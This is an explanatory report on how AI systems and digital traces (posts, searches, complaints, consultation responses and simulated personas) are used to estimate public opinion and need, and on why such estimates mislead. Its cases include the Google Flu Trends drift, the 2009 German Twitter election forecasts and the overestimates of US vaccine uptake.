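# Risks of AI systems that infer public will from digital traces

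## What governments read as public will, and how

For decades, governments relied mainly on household surveys, opinion polls and public meetings to estimate what their citizens think and need. Many now also use digital traces, the records left by online or phone activity, such as searches, posts, call records, complaints and responses to online consultations. AI systems sort and summarise these records to produce estimates for officials, and some also imitate the citizens themselves.

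GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has built an app called Echo that imitates public reactions to announcements. *Before It Goes Public*, which GovTech published in September 2026, describes how it works. A public officer pastes in a draft announcement, and the app generates possible reactions from AI personas, each standing for a type of Singaporean. The team tried it on a sample Budget announcement of a S$2 billion top-up to a scheme that helps employers pay for wage rises over three years. The output for a small-business owner persona included objections about cost, regulation and manpower. The output for another persona, labelled the "critical intellectual", included a question about what would change structurally after the three years. The officer gets both reactions in one pass, whereas focus groups can take months to recruit, run and analyse. GovTech cautions that the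 personas do not represent public opinion and that officers should treat the output as questions to put to real people.

An officer with a deadline may not heed that caveat. A few terms from statistics help in judging when such an estimate is good enough to inform a decision. The target population is the people whose opinion or need the estimate is meant to describe. In a probability sample, every member of that population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, but because statisticians know them, they can weight the answers and calculate a margin of error. They can't do this for the people who happened to post about a policy. A nowcast estimates the current value of something whose official figure arrives later. Google Flu Trends, which estimated current flu levels from searches, is the best-known example. A benchmark is a slower, more trusted measurement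 that analysts use to check a faster one.

American jobs figures show how a benchmark works, although the early estimate comes from a survey of employers and not from digital traces. The survey covers about 26% of employment, and statisticians later revise its results against unemployment-insurance records that cover about 97%. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, lists the revisions for one month. The initial estimate of job growth for July 2023 was 187,000. It was revised to 157,000, then to 236,000, then to 184,000 after one comparison with the insurance records and to 148,000 after another, a year and a half after the initial estimate. All of these figures lie within the survey's margin of error of about 130,000 either way. Because statisticians repeat this process every year, users know roughly how wrong the early estimate tends to be. There is no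 near-complete record of public opinion to check against, so an estimate of what people think about a bus route, for example, can go uncorrected indefinitely.

### Opinion, pressure, judgement and need

"What the public wants" can mean several things, as one example shows. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Using AI to Build Shared Context for Governing*, Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, recalls opening a park in the 1990s and hearing complaints when he had expected thanks. The designers had put the basketball courts, which were noisy at night, on the side where older neighbours lived.

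Those complaints were views that people actively pressed on their government, and the city learned from them something it had missed. But it could not learn from them what the neighbourhood as a whole thought. That is the sum of private opinions, meaning what each resident would answer if asked, including residents with no strong feelings and those who never attend a ribbon-cutting. The complaints also did not show what residents would have concluded after studying the site plan and discussing it with the basketball players. Citizens' assemblies try to produce this kind of deliberated judgement. Organisers draw members by lot, give them evidence and time to argue, and ask for recommendations at the end. Ireland convened one before its 2018 referendum on abortion.

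None of these is the definitive public will. A consultation exists so that people can argue for their views, and one response with a good argument or an overlooked fact may deserve more weight than a thousand with neither. Officials misread a consultation when they treat the number of responses supporting a view as a measure of how many people hold it.

The economist Thiemo Fetzer argues that institutions which moved from asking people questions to scraping platforms began collecting a different kind of information. A respondent who feels misunderstood in an interview can clarify, while a post is often a performance for an audience on a platform that rewards reach. Passive listening therefore gives too much weight to people who are the most vocal, the most mobilised and the most comfortable on the platform. Fetzer notes that surveys can mislead too, because people shade their answers to look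 acceptable to the interviewer, and he would keep passive signals as a complement to surveys. His argument describes mechanisms, so analysts still have to measure how far posts and private opinions diverge on each issue.

Need is a separate matter, because a person may need something and never voice it. New Jersey's government uses AI to link residents' records across programmes such as SNAP (food aid) and Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes). According to Dave Cole, the state's chief innovation officer, whom Goldsmith cites, this has helped to identify about 100,000 families a year who were eligible for benefits and would otherwise have gone without. Complaints would have been a poor way to find these families, since people don't complain about missing a benefit they have never heard of. But the records show only eligibility, which is the state's definition of need and may not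 match the family's.

### Where the estimates come from

Governments infer public will from three kinds of data. The first is passive traces, the records people leave while doing something else, such as searching, posting or carrying a phone. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the UK's Government Digital Service, describes two public pilots of an AI assistant for the government's website. Over 18 months, more than 10,000 people asked the assistant 26,000 questions on subjects from tax to visas. The agency mainly wanted to test the assistant's accuracy, safety and speed, but it also ranks the pilots among its largest user research exercises. People asked about their own affairs and were not trying to advise the government, which makes their questions candid but hard to interpret. A burst of questions about one benefit could mean that more people need it or that the official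 page about it is confusing.

Social media posts are the same kind of evidence, and researchers have tested their use on real policies. In *The “Social Side” of Public Policy*, Ceron and Negri analysed Twitter comments on two Italian reforms of 2014–15, of the labour market and of schools. They conclude that such data can help policymakers rate options while drafting a policy and follow opinion while implementing it. They call the method a fast and cheap supplement that cannot replace other research.

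Solicited traces are records people leave because a public body invited them to, such as consultation responses, complaints and repair requests. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Driving Change with AI* describes how the city used AI to analyse 27,000 opinions for its long-term plan, the Tokyo 2050 Strategy. The software grouped similar opinions and drew each one as a dot on a map, so that planners could see clusters of concern. Tokyo has some 14 million people, so this is about one opinion for every 500 residents. A pollster could use far fewer people by choosing them at random. Here people decided for themselves whether to respond, so a large cluster on the map may represent a large group in Tokyo or only a group that is more inclined to write to the city.

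The UK's Department for Transport uses its own tool to sort consultation responses, which are solicited traces, into themes. The tool runs on Google's models, and Google lists the Integrated National Transport Strategy and new rules for booking driving tests among the tool's uses.

Simulated respondents, the last type, are language models prompted to answer as a given kind of person would. Echo is a government example. Its personas are based on transcripts of focus groups with real Singaporeans, but no citizen has reacted to the draft being tested. This matters because Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly. Echo can still be used to suggest questions for a focus group, but not as a substitute for a poll.

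### From a person's act to an official's decision

Estimates built on traces pass through the same five steps, and each step can fail in its own way.

1. **A person acts.** Those who search, post or respond may differ from those who do not, and the act may not mean what the analyst takes it to mean.
2. **A platform records the act.** A change in the platform's design or rules can alter the record while opinion stays where it was.
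3. **Someone assembles a dataset.** Organised campaigns, fake accounts and machine-written text can get in, and genuine responses can fall out.
4. **A model turns the dataset into an estimate.** The model may misread or merge what people wrote, or apply a relation between traces and opinion that no longer holds.
5. **An official decides.** The official may take the estimate for more than it is, and the decision may change how people behave and so what they record next.

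Good work at a later step rarely fixes problems from an earlier one. If software summarises every response to a consultation perfectly, officials have a perfect account of the people who responded but know no more than before about everyone else. This matters when reading the evaluations that governments publish. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool v1.0 evaluation*, for instance, compares the tool's performance with human benchmarks. That is a proper test of the model's step, but it doesn't measure how well the responses represent the public.

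An official who asks a chatbot for policy advice cannot check whose views went into the answer, or from which year. Stacey (2025), in *AI Technology minister asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, reported that Peter Kyle, then the UK's science and technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why British businesses were not adopting AI. A chatbot's answer to such a question draws on text that people wrote for other purposes and that a company collected for training.

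Outsiders have even less information. The Kyle records became public through a freedom of information request, but AlgorithmWatch's *AI chatbots influence governments' decisions* reports that later requests in the UK were refused. In Germany, an official reply stated that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, does not use chatbots as minister, although he had spoken of using them for one to two hours a day.

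### Why governments want these estimates

Without a flawed estimate of public opinion, governments often have no estimate at all. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes a 2022 directive that told prison staff in England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources justified it by saying that soft language had damaged public confidence in the justice system. Gilbert, who was working in government at the time, has found no polling on the question. She also describes a £3.7 billion probation reform, launched in 2014, that paid contractors by results. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, so nobody had an early signal that the scheme was going wrong. A sound nowcast would provide such a signal.

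Officials who want evidence may not have time to collect it. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, the former Downing Street adviser Ben Warner recalls working on the prime minister's green industrial plan with many questions and no survey data to answer them. The reply to any request for data was "no, we don't have time to get it". Warner now runs a company that sells synthetic audiences, so he has a commercial interest in making this point, but the time pressure he describes is real enough.

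Cost also encourages governments to use AI to analyse consultation responses. The UK government's press release *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* puts the analysis of about 500 consultations a year at 75,000 working days and £20 million in staff costs. That average of 150 days and £40,000 per consultation explains the appeal of Consult, the sorting tool announced in the press release. In the trial described in MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), an AI tool cut the analysis of planning responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Such tools reduce the cost of learning what respondents wrote, but not the cost of finding out what people who didn't respond think.

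Surveys struggle with local detail. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, has the same sample of 60,000 eligible households as in 1981, though the population is 61% larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* that each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago, and that a net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the headline unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. A sample that thin is of little use to a mayor who wants to know about one district, whereas service requests and phone records include a place and a time.

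The survey's response rate has also fallen over 15 years, from the low 90s to the upper 60s in percentage terms. It reached 64% in November 2025, the lowest in recent history according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* The problem is worse in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended publications based on the Labour Force Survey between October 2023 and February 2024 because of quality problems. ONS (2026) reports that higher incentives for respondents and more interviewers have since brought an improvement, so the decline is partly a matter of money. Even so, ONS put the response rate for January to March 2026 at only 25.5%, not counting households whose answers statisticians had filled in from earlier interviews.

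Surveys still have advantages over traces, even when few people respond. Low response does not by itself make a survey wrong, and GAO notes that studies by agency staff found only limited effects on the accuracy of the American household survey. A statistical office that draws a sample also has a list of the addresses it chose, so it knows which of them did not answer. ONS can report, for example, that people in their twenties, the unemployed, people in households of six or more and people in inner London are more likely to drop out between interviews. An agency that works from searches, posts or consultation responses has no such list of the people who stayed silent.

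## Who leaves traces and what the traces measure

An agency can work out beforehand where an estimate from traces is likely to go wrong, even without a list of the people who stayed silent. Survey researchers have long used the Total Survey Error framework as a checklist for this purpose. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts it for traces from online platforms. It keeps the framework's division between measurement errors, which arise when the analyst misreads what the recorded people think, and representation errors, which arise when those people differ from the target population.

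### Estimating support for a road charge

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre. An official wants to know what share of adult residents support the plan, and an analyst tries to estimate this from social media posts. The errors that Sen and colleagues describe, using approval of the US president as their running example, also occur here.

An analyst who counts positive posts that mention the charge may not be measuring support for it. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a trace measures what the analyst takes it to measure. A pollster can ask residents whether they support the charge, but the people who posted were not answering that question. Someone who writes that the mayor has lost all sense over the charge may dislike the mayor more than the charge. Another resident may like the idea but think the price is too high. In the presidential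 example, a tweet about the president's private life is weak evidence of how its author rates the president's work.

The choice of platform introduces both measurement and representation errors. Measurement errors arise because a platform's design and customs shape what people write. A tight character limit leaves little room for conditions such as "yes, if the buses improve", and people who expect hostile replies may tone down their views. The data is also unrepresentative because many residents have no account, while some accounts belong to businesses, bots or people who live elsewhere. Analysts often can't separate the two kinds of error, because a resident who has an account but is afraid to post is as absent from the data as one who never joined.

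Next the analyst collects posts, usually by searching for keywords. A search for "congestion charge" brings in posts about other cities and misses posts by residents who write "the new car tax". If opponents prefer the second phrase, the search leaves out their opposition, and those who never use the first phrase drop out of the dataset entirely. Frequent posters have more chances of being included. The platform can add to the distortion by releasing only part of its data. Sen and colleagues cite research that found significant differences between two samples of tweets that Twitter offered, a free 1% sample and a commercial 10% sample.

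Software then does most of the cleaning and labelling. A spam filter may discard genuine posts. A program built to judge the tone of film reviews may misclassify posts that use local slang. Programs that guess each author's sex, age or home district also make mistakes, and make more for some groups than for others. For example, gender classifiers that work from photographs have had higher error rates for African Americans than for white Americans.

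Even if every post is labelled correctly, the analyst has to decide whether to count posts or people. If one resident posts 40 times against the charge and 20 residents post once each in favour, two-thirds of the posts are hostile, but 20 of the 21 people who posted support the charge. The analyst may then weight the results to match the city's mix of ages and sexes. That helps only if the people who posted think like other residents of the same age and sex, and they may not on a subject that makes some people angry enough to post.

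An analyst can use this checklist to find errors but not to work out how large they are. For representation errors, an equation shows what their size depends on.

### What a large dataset is worth

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that three quantities determine how far the average in a dataset lies from the average in the population:

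estimate − truth = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that the dataset records, and σ is the spread of opinion, measured as a standard deviation. For a yes-or-no question, σ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the population splits evenly. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the dataset and holding the opinion. If supporters are more likely than opponents to be in the dataset, ρ is positive and the estimate is too high.

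Each person has a marker R, equal to 1 if they are in the dataset and 0 otherwise. The average opinion in the dataset minus the average in the population equals the covariance of R and opinion, divided by f, the fraction of the population in the dataset. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). The difference is therefore the correlation between R and opinion, times the standard deviation of opinion, times √((1 − f)/f). This equation holds however the data were collected, whether from polls or tweets, provided the recorded opinions match people's true opinions. Any measurement error adds a separate term.

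Meng's main case is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey of voters, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, Meng put ρ at about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even a value this small can cause a substantial error. If 1% of the 231 million eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, state their preference, and exactly half the electorate supports Trump, the error is −0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5, or about −0.025. The estimate of Trump's support would be 47.5% instead of 50%. This error occurs if 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else.

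An analyst who mistook the 2.3 million for a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, roughly a fortieth of the actual error. A simple random sample gives everyone the same chance of selection, and with 400 people its typical error is 2.5 points. The 2.3 million answers are therefore about as accurate as 400 random ones, and a random sample of 1,000, with a typical error of 1.6 points, would be more accurate. Collecting ten times as many answers in the same proportions would leave the estimate at 47.5% and shrink the stated margin to 0.02 points. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

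The comparison makes polls look better than they are, because people refuse to take part in polls too, and their refusals can also be related to their opinions. Size does help once a dataset covers nearly everyone. The insurance records behind American jobs figures reach 97% coverage, which makes the middle term of the equation 0.18. For a dataset that covers 1%, that term is 9.95, so the same ρ produces more than fifty times as much error. Posts and consultation responses almost never come close to 97% coverage.

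Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because R doesn't vary among the people in it. The calculation requires a benchmark, such as an election result. Officials without one can still ask how lopsided participation would have to be before it mattered. Suppose Tokyo's residents were evenly split over a proposal in the long-term plan on which the city collected opinions, and planners could accept an error of three percentage points. To stay within that limit, neither side could be more than about 13% likelier than the other to write in. That condition is hard to meet when a proposal is contested, because the people who stand to lose often have the stronger reason to write.

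### Vaccine surveys that were large and wrong

The 2021 US vaccination campaign gave researchers a rare chance to calculate ρ for real surveys. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys of US adults with the official count of people who had received a first dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled that count from state and local offices, and none of the surveys used it to adjust its results.

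| Survey | How it found respondents | Average responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Random draws from active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Random draws from households for which the Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by post from a national address list, with tablets and internet access for members who had none at home | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

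The smallest survey came closest to the official figure, which fell within its 95% confidence intervals in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart, and they missed the official figure. Bradley and colleagues calculate that the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10, meaning that a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been equally accurate.

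Education is part of the explanation. Adults with no more than a high-school education make up 39% of the population but were only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, because the survey's weights did not include education. In the surveys' own data, people without a degree were less likely to have had the vaccine. But the Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points. Within each group, people who answered must still have differed in some other way from people who did not. Political allegiance and living in a rural area are possible differences. Political allegiance is related both to vaccination and to answering surveys, but the Census Bureau may not ask about it.

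The researchers also ran the reverse test, reweighting one wave of the Axios-Ipsos data using only age and gender, two variables that the Facebook survey used. This made the estimate one point worse, leaving it two points too high, while the Facebook survey's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high. Most of the Axios-Ipsos survey's advantage in accuracy therefore came from careful recruitment rather than weighting.

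Large, imperfect surveys can get comparisons between places or dates wrong, as well as the level. The people who run them often defend them by saying that the comparisons are sound even if the level is off, and the Facebook survey's organisers had described comparisons as its purpose. But both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising, and in March 2021 their rankings of the states barely agreed with the official ranking, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. By May the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, so the surveys had become useful for ranking states, but nobody could have known this without the official figures.

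The official count used as the benchmark also had faults, such as late reports from the states, and Bradley and colleagues checked their results against errors of 5% and 10% in it. Smaller surveys can be inaccurate too. Of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they examined, two missed the benchmark.

Officials who work with posts or complaints have weaker evidence than either of the large surveys provided. Both surveys selected people at random and asked them directly whether they had been vaccinated, neither of which an analyst of posts can do.

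### Who joins an argument online

Even if a platform's users matched the public perfectly, their posts could misrepresent public opinion, because users do not join every discussion at the same rate. Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023) call this participation bias. In *Quantifying participation biases on social media*, they built a model to estimate it and applied the model to arguments about gun control on Twitter.

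The model uses the opinions expressed on Twitter to estimate the mix of people expressing them, without guessing any individual user's party. In a 2019 poll, 86% of Democratic men and 92% of Democratic women said that controlling gun violence was more important than protecting gun rights, compared with 20% of Republican men and 26% of Republican women. If people express the same views on Twitter as they do to pollsters, the overall opinion on Twitter must be an average of those four figures, weighted by each group's share of participants. One poll question is not enough to determine four unknown weights, so the researchers used eight. They sorted about three million tweets into views for and against, estimated the overall opinion on each question, and had the model find the mix of participants most likely to have produced all eight results.

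Twitter's users at the time were about 60% Democratic and 35% Republican, with equal numbers of men and women. The model estimated that participants in the gun debate were 41% Democrats and 59% Republicans, and that 53% were men. By a rough calculation from the poll figures, the share putting gun control first would be about 65% with Twitter's overall party mix, but about 50% with the estimated mix of participants. An analyst who knew only that Twitter leaned Democratic, and gave Republicans extra weight to compensate, would have corrected in the wrong direction.

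These figures depend on the assumption that group members who post hold the same views as those who don't. Republicans who argue about guns online may well be more opposed to gun control than other Republicans. If so, their stronger views would lead the model to overestimate the number of Republicans. The researchers tested the model's accuracy on simulated platforms, where they knew the right answer, but couldn't do the same for Twitter. As indirect support, they offer results from a method that infers gender from profiles, which put the share of men even higher, at 57%. They also point to a Pew Research Center poll that found Republicans 3.4 times more likely than Democrats to say they visited websites about guns. This evidence makes the direction of the estimates plausible, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy.

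Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* reports that the model also needs representative surveys on the same topic. An official who has those surveys already has a better measure of public opinion than the tweets. The model adds an account of who is arguing, which helps in interpreting a sudden burst of posts. Valentino hopes it will also make changes in opinion easier to follow without repeated, costly surveys, though that would require the relation between posts and opinion to stay stable between surveys.

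There are few figures on how far today's posters differ from the wider public on a particular policy. Newer research has begun to count the people who read but do not post. Baqir (2025), in *Unveiling the drivers of active participation in social media discourse*, uses data on what people view as well as what they do, because earlier studies had left out those who consume content without interacting with it. Tech Policy Press' *What a New Study Reveals About the Production-Consumption Gap on Social Media* describes similar concerns about the most outspoken users, who are the small, visible part of public opinion and may give observers a false idea of what the majority thinks. According to the study it covers, this distortion could affect legislators' positions.

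### Mentions of a party and votes for it

A well-known dispute over using tweets to predict Germany's federal election of September 2009 involved more than selection. For *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues collected 104,003 tweets from the weeks before the vote that named one of the six parties in parliament or one of their leading politicians. They reported that the mere number of tweets mentioning a party reflected its result. The average gap between a party's share of mentions and its share of the vote was 1.65 percentage points, close to the accuracy of conventional polls.

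Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the exercise with tweets they collected themselves. For the same parties and dates, they got an average gap of 1.51 points, so the original finding held up. They then added the Pirate Party, which was small but had lively support online.

| Party | Share of votes | Share of Twitter mentions |
|---|---|---|
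| CDU | 28.4% | 18.6% |
| SPD | 24.0% | 14.7% |
| FDP | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| The Left | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Greens | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| CSU | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| Pirate Party | 2.1% | 34.8% |

The vote shares count only votes for these seven parties. The method would have predicted that the Pirates would win the election, and the average gap rose to more than nine points.

Jungherr and colleagues argue that leaving out the Pirates can't be justified by saying everyone knew they had no chance of entering parliament. People knew this largely from opinion polls, they argue, and a method that needs polls to decide which parties to count cannot replace polls. The choice of dates also affected the results. When they extended the count from 19 September to election day, the average gap for the original six parties grew from 1.51 to 2.13 points. When they used only 17 to 19 September, it was 3.34. A sound measure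 of voting intention should not get worse as the vote approaches, and Tumasjan and colleagues had given no reason for their dates.

Mentions are a poor measure of support. People name a party to praise it, mock it or share news about it, and the method counts all of these as votes. It may have worked for the six established parties because large parties attract both more votes and more talk. If so, mentions would not match votes for any party whose followers talked about it unusually often.

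Representation errors also affected the forecast. Tumasjan and colleagues themselves found that heavy and very heavy users wrote 44% of the messages. In a talk summarised in Snurb's *What Do Twitter Patterns around Elections Actually Tell Us?* (2013), Jungherr attributed the Pirates' prominence to the kind of people who were on Twitter in Germany at the time. Knowing who these users were would not have fixed the forecast, because even a representative sample of voters can mention a party they don't intend to vote for.

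The first study's estimate matched its benchmark well. But one match, on parties and dates that the analysts chose without a stated rule, could not show that mentions measure support. An official who hears that a tool correctly estimated the last result should ask which cases the developers left out.

### Telling low need from low reporting

Complaints and repair requests are similarly ambiguous. When a city receives few reports of fallen trees from a neighbourhood, there may be few fallen trees there or few people who report them. The city can't tell which, because it relies on the reports to find the trees. If it measures need by the number of reports, it will send its crews to the places where people complain most.

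*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports, which cities often log anyway, to separate how common problems are from how readily residents report them. The first report of a damaged tree establishes that the problem exists. Any further reports from other people before an inspector arrives show how readily residents report it. The researchers divide the number of these later reports by the total time between first report and inspection. Suppose a district has 100 damaged trees, each inspected ten days after its first report, and residents send 50 further reports in those 1,000 tree-days. The reporting rate is 0.05 per tree per day. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, a problem there goes unreported for 20 days on average. Because the rate is per tree, a district with few damaged trees is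 not mistaken for one where residents rarely report them.

They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that the public sent to New York's parks department between mid-2017 and mid-2020, after removing repeat reports by the same caller. They found that people in Manhattan reported problems of the same type and severity about twice as fast as people in Queens. A hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For roots damaging a pavement or sewer, which are harder to notice, the averages were 111 and 221 days. People in some small districts reported problems three times as fast as people in others.

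Reporting was faster where more people lived close together, probably because more people walk past each tree. It was also faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population, and these links changed little after adjusting for density. The researchers do not claim that any of these characteristics causes faster reporting, since the characteristics tend to occur together. They also found large gaps between neighbourhoods in more than 900,000 Chicago reports about streets and water, but some of the links with income and other characteristics differed from New York's. A correction worked out in one city may therefore be wrong for another.

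A simpler measure, the number of recorded problems per tree, would have misled the department. When Liu and colleagues compared it with their estimates, they found that residents of areas with more recorded problems were, if anything, a little slower to report each one. A city that took a low count as a sign of reluctant residents could have sent its extra inspectors to the wrong places.

Delays in reporting add to the department's own delays. Workers resolved the most dangerous problems within about two days of when they occurred in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. The department was considering several responses, including ranking jobs by the estimated date of the damage instead of the date of the first report, and sending inspectors to areas where people report slowly without waiting for complaints. Either would let the department keep using complaints without assuming that they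 show where the need is.

The method requires an agency that keeps duplicate reports, and problems that several strangers can each notice and report independently, such as potholes and fallen trees. It does not easily handle bed bugs in a flat or an outbreak of food poisoning, because the people affected are likely to talk to one another before anyone calls the city. To find out how common those problems are in a neighbourhood where few people file reports, officials still have to inspect homes or ask residents.

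## How a working signal drifts

An estimate from traces can match its benchmark for years and then go wrong, even though nobody has altered the model. The usual reason is drift, a change over time in how the traces relate to what analysts estimate from them. A successful comparison with a benchmark, such as a correct election forecast, therefore shows only that a method worked on that date. Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a method that stopped working. US health authorities kept publishing the figures that Google had designed the tool to anticipate, so outsiders could see when its estimates diverged from those figures and by how much.

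### Google Flu Trends

The CDC tracks flu through nearly 3,000 healthcare providers. Each week they report how many of their patients have a fever with a cough or sore throat, and the CDC publishes these cases as a share of all visits. The first figure comes out six days after the week ends, and late reports can change it for weeks. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the same share from searches, with a delay of about a day.

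To build Google Flu Trends, engineers began with the 50 million search queries that Americans used most often. They compared the weekly frequency of each query with the CDC's past flu figures, which gave them 1,152 data points, and kept the 45 queries that matched best. With 50 million candidates and so few points to match, many queries were bound to fit by coincidence, a problem statisticians call overfitting. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rise and fall with flu because both peak in winter. The engineers removed these searches by hand, but they had no sure way to find every query that followed winter rather than flu.

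In spring 2009 a new strain, H1N1 or swine flu, spread outside the normal season, and Flu Trends missed it. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, added up how far flu-like illness rose above its expected level in each week of that first wave. The total was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's. They also compared the tool's fit before and after launch, using R², on which 1 is a perfect match. Nationally, R² was 0.91 over the years used to build the model and 0.64 over the weeks after launch, which were not used to build it. For New York City, where only statewide estimates were available, it fell from 0.89 to 0.03.

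Google rebuilt the model in September 2009, using data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. When its engineers applied the new version to the spring wave, it gave an excess of 9.7 points, close to the official 10.3. They had fitted it to data that included the spring wave, so the close match didn't show that it could predict a new one. When a supplier shows officials a chart of how well its current model follows past events, that model may also have been fitted to those events.

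Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new model overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. It overshot the true level by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and did worse in the next one, when its estimate peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits. The CDC's figure had peaked three weeks earlier, at 6.1%.

Officials already had the CDC's earlier figures, and a simple projection from those was more accurate than the tool. Without a better option, they might still have found the tool useful despite its large errors.

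| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points of doctor visits) |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Projection from earlier CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Flu Trends and CDC figures combined | 0.232 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between an estimate and the final CDC figure. The projection used only the normal seasonal pattern and already published CDC figures, which usually came out after a two-week delay. Even three-week-old CDC figures were a better guide to current flu levels than Flu Trends.

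The combined model had the smallest error, about half that of Flu Trends and a quarter below that of the projection, so searches did contain information about flu that the official figures lacked. The combination worked partly because Flu Trends' errors tended to persist from one week to the next. Anyone who compared its past estimates with the CDC's figures could have corrected for much of this.

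### Panic, platform changes or neglect

In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013) at Google concluded that Flu Trends was susceptible to heavy media coverage, which had led worried people to search for information about flu. When the tool launched, the New York Times printed one of the queries that Google was monitoring, and according to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*, so many readers tried it that they skewed the results.

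But a scare normally lasts weeks, and the overestimates lasted two years. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), a follow-up by the academics who had documented the overestimates, attributes at least part of the problem to changes Google made to its own search engine.

Two of the changes could have had this effect. In June 2011 Google reported that it was suggesting additional search terms, so a person who looked up flu might then see flu treatments suggested. In February 2012 it reported that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough, some of whom would then have looked up how to tell a cold from flu. Flu Trends relied on a fixed relation between the frequency of certain searches and the amount of flu, so the extra searches prompted by these improvements could push its estimates up even when flu had not increased.

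Searches for flu treatments, and for the difference between colds and flu, rose and fell with the tool's errors, as the platform explanation predicts. This doesn't rule out panic, since healthy people who are afraid of flu may search for the same things. Critics of the panic explanation also point out that the 2009 model had coped with scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. That is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to Olson and colleagues, Google fitted the model to data from September 2003 to September 2009, which included all of the first scare and the start of the second.

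The most plausible account is that platform changes caused a lasting upward bias and news coverage added to the peak in early 2013. Outsiders could not test this properly because Google never published the list of 45 queries and kept changing its search engine, reporting 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone.

On another view, the real problem with Flu Trends was poor maintenance. A flu model needs regular retraining, just as an email filter trained on the spam of 2009 would need updating by 2013. Santillana (2014) proposed a version that reselects its search queries and updates every week as new CDC figures arrive. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, compared an adaptive model that used both Flu Trends and past flu levels with one that used past levels alone. Adding the search data reduced the average error on new weeks by 16.0%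 to 52.7%.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, offer the fullest defence. They corrected each week's estimate with the previous three weeks of data, using only the incomplete CDC figures officials would have had at the time. The mean squared error, which weights large misses more heavily than small ones, fell by 44% over four ordinary seasons and from 5.75 to 0.62 in the disastrous 2012–13 season.

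Their figures support retraining but also show its limits. In each of the four ordinary seasons, the corrected tool beat a forecast made from the CDC's figures alone. In 2012–13 it did not, because the CDC-only forecast had an error of only 0.43. Correction would have made a very bad estimate tolerable that winter, but officials would still have done better using the CDC's figures alone. Google stopped publishing the estimates in August 2015 and gave no reason.

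All of these repairs depend on a new official figure every week. An agency that uses posts to follow opinion about a road charge may have one poll a year to check against, or none. It would not know that its model needed retraining and would have nothing to retrain it with.

### Four causes of drift

When an estimate starts to drift from its benchmark, the remedy depends on the cause. Drift has four main causes, and each tends to produce a different symptom.

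| Cause | Example | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Changed user base | Poorer customers give up their phone numbers | The overall estimate moves, but the estimate for people present throughout does not |
| Changed behaviour | People use WhatsApp instead of ordinary calls | The same people leave different traces, often on several platforms or just after a news event |
| Changed platform | A search engine starts to suggest queries | One platform's data changes abruptly, including data on unrelated topics |
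| Changed link between trace and target | Families lose income but use their phones as before | The traces look normal while errors against the benchmark grow |

Analysts can check for a changed user base by following a fixed group of accounts. If support for a policy falls across the whole dataset but holds steady among people who have posted all along, the fall is probably due to new users arriving or old ones leaving.

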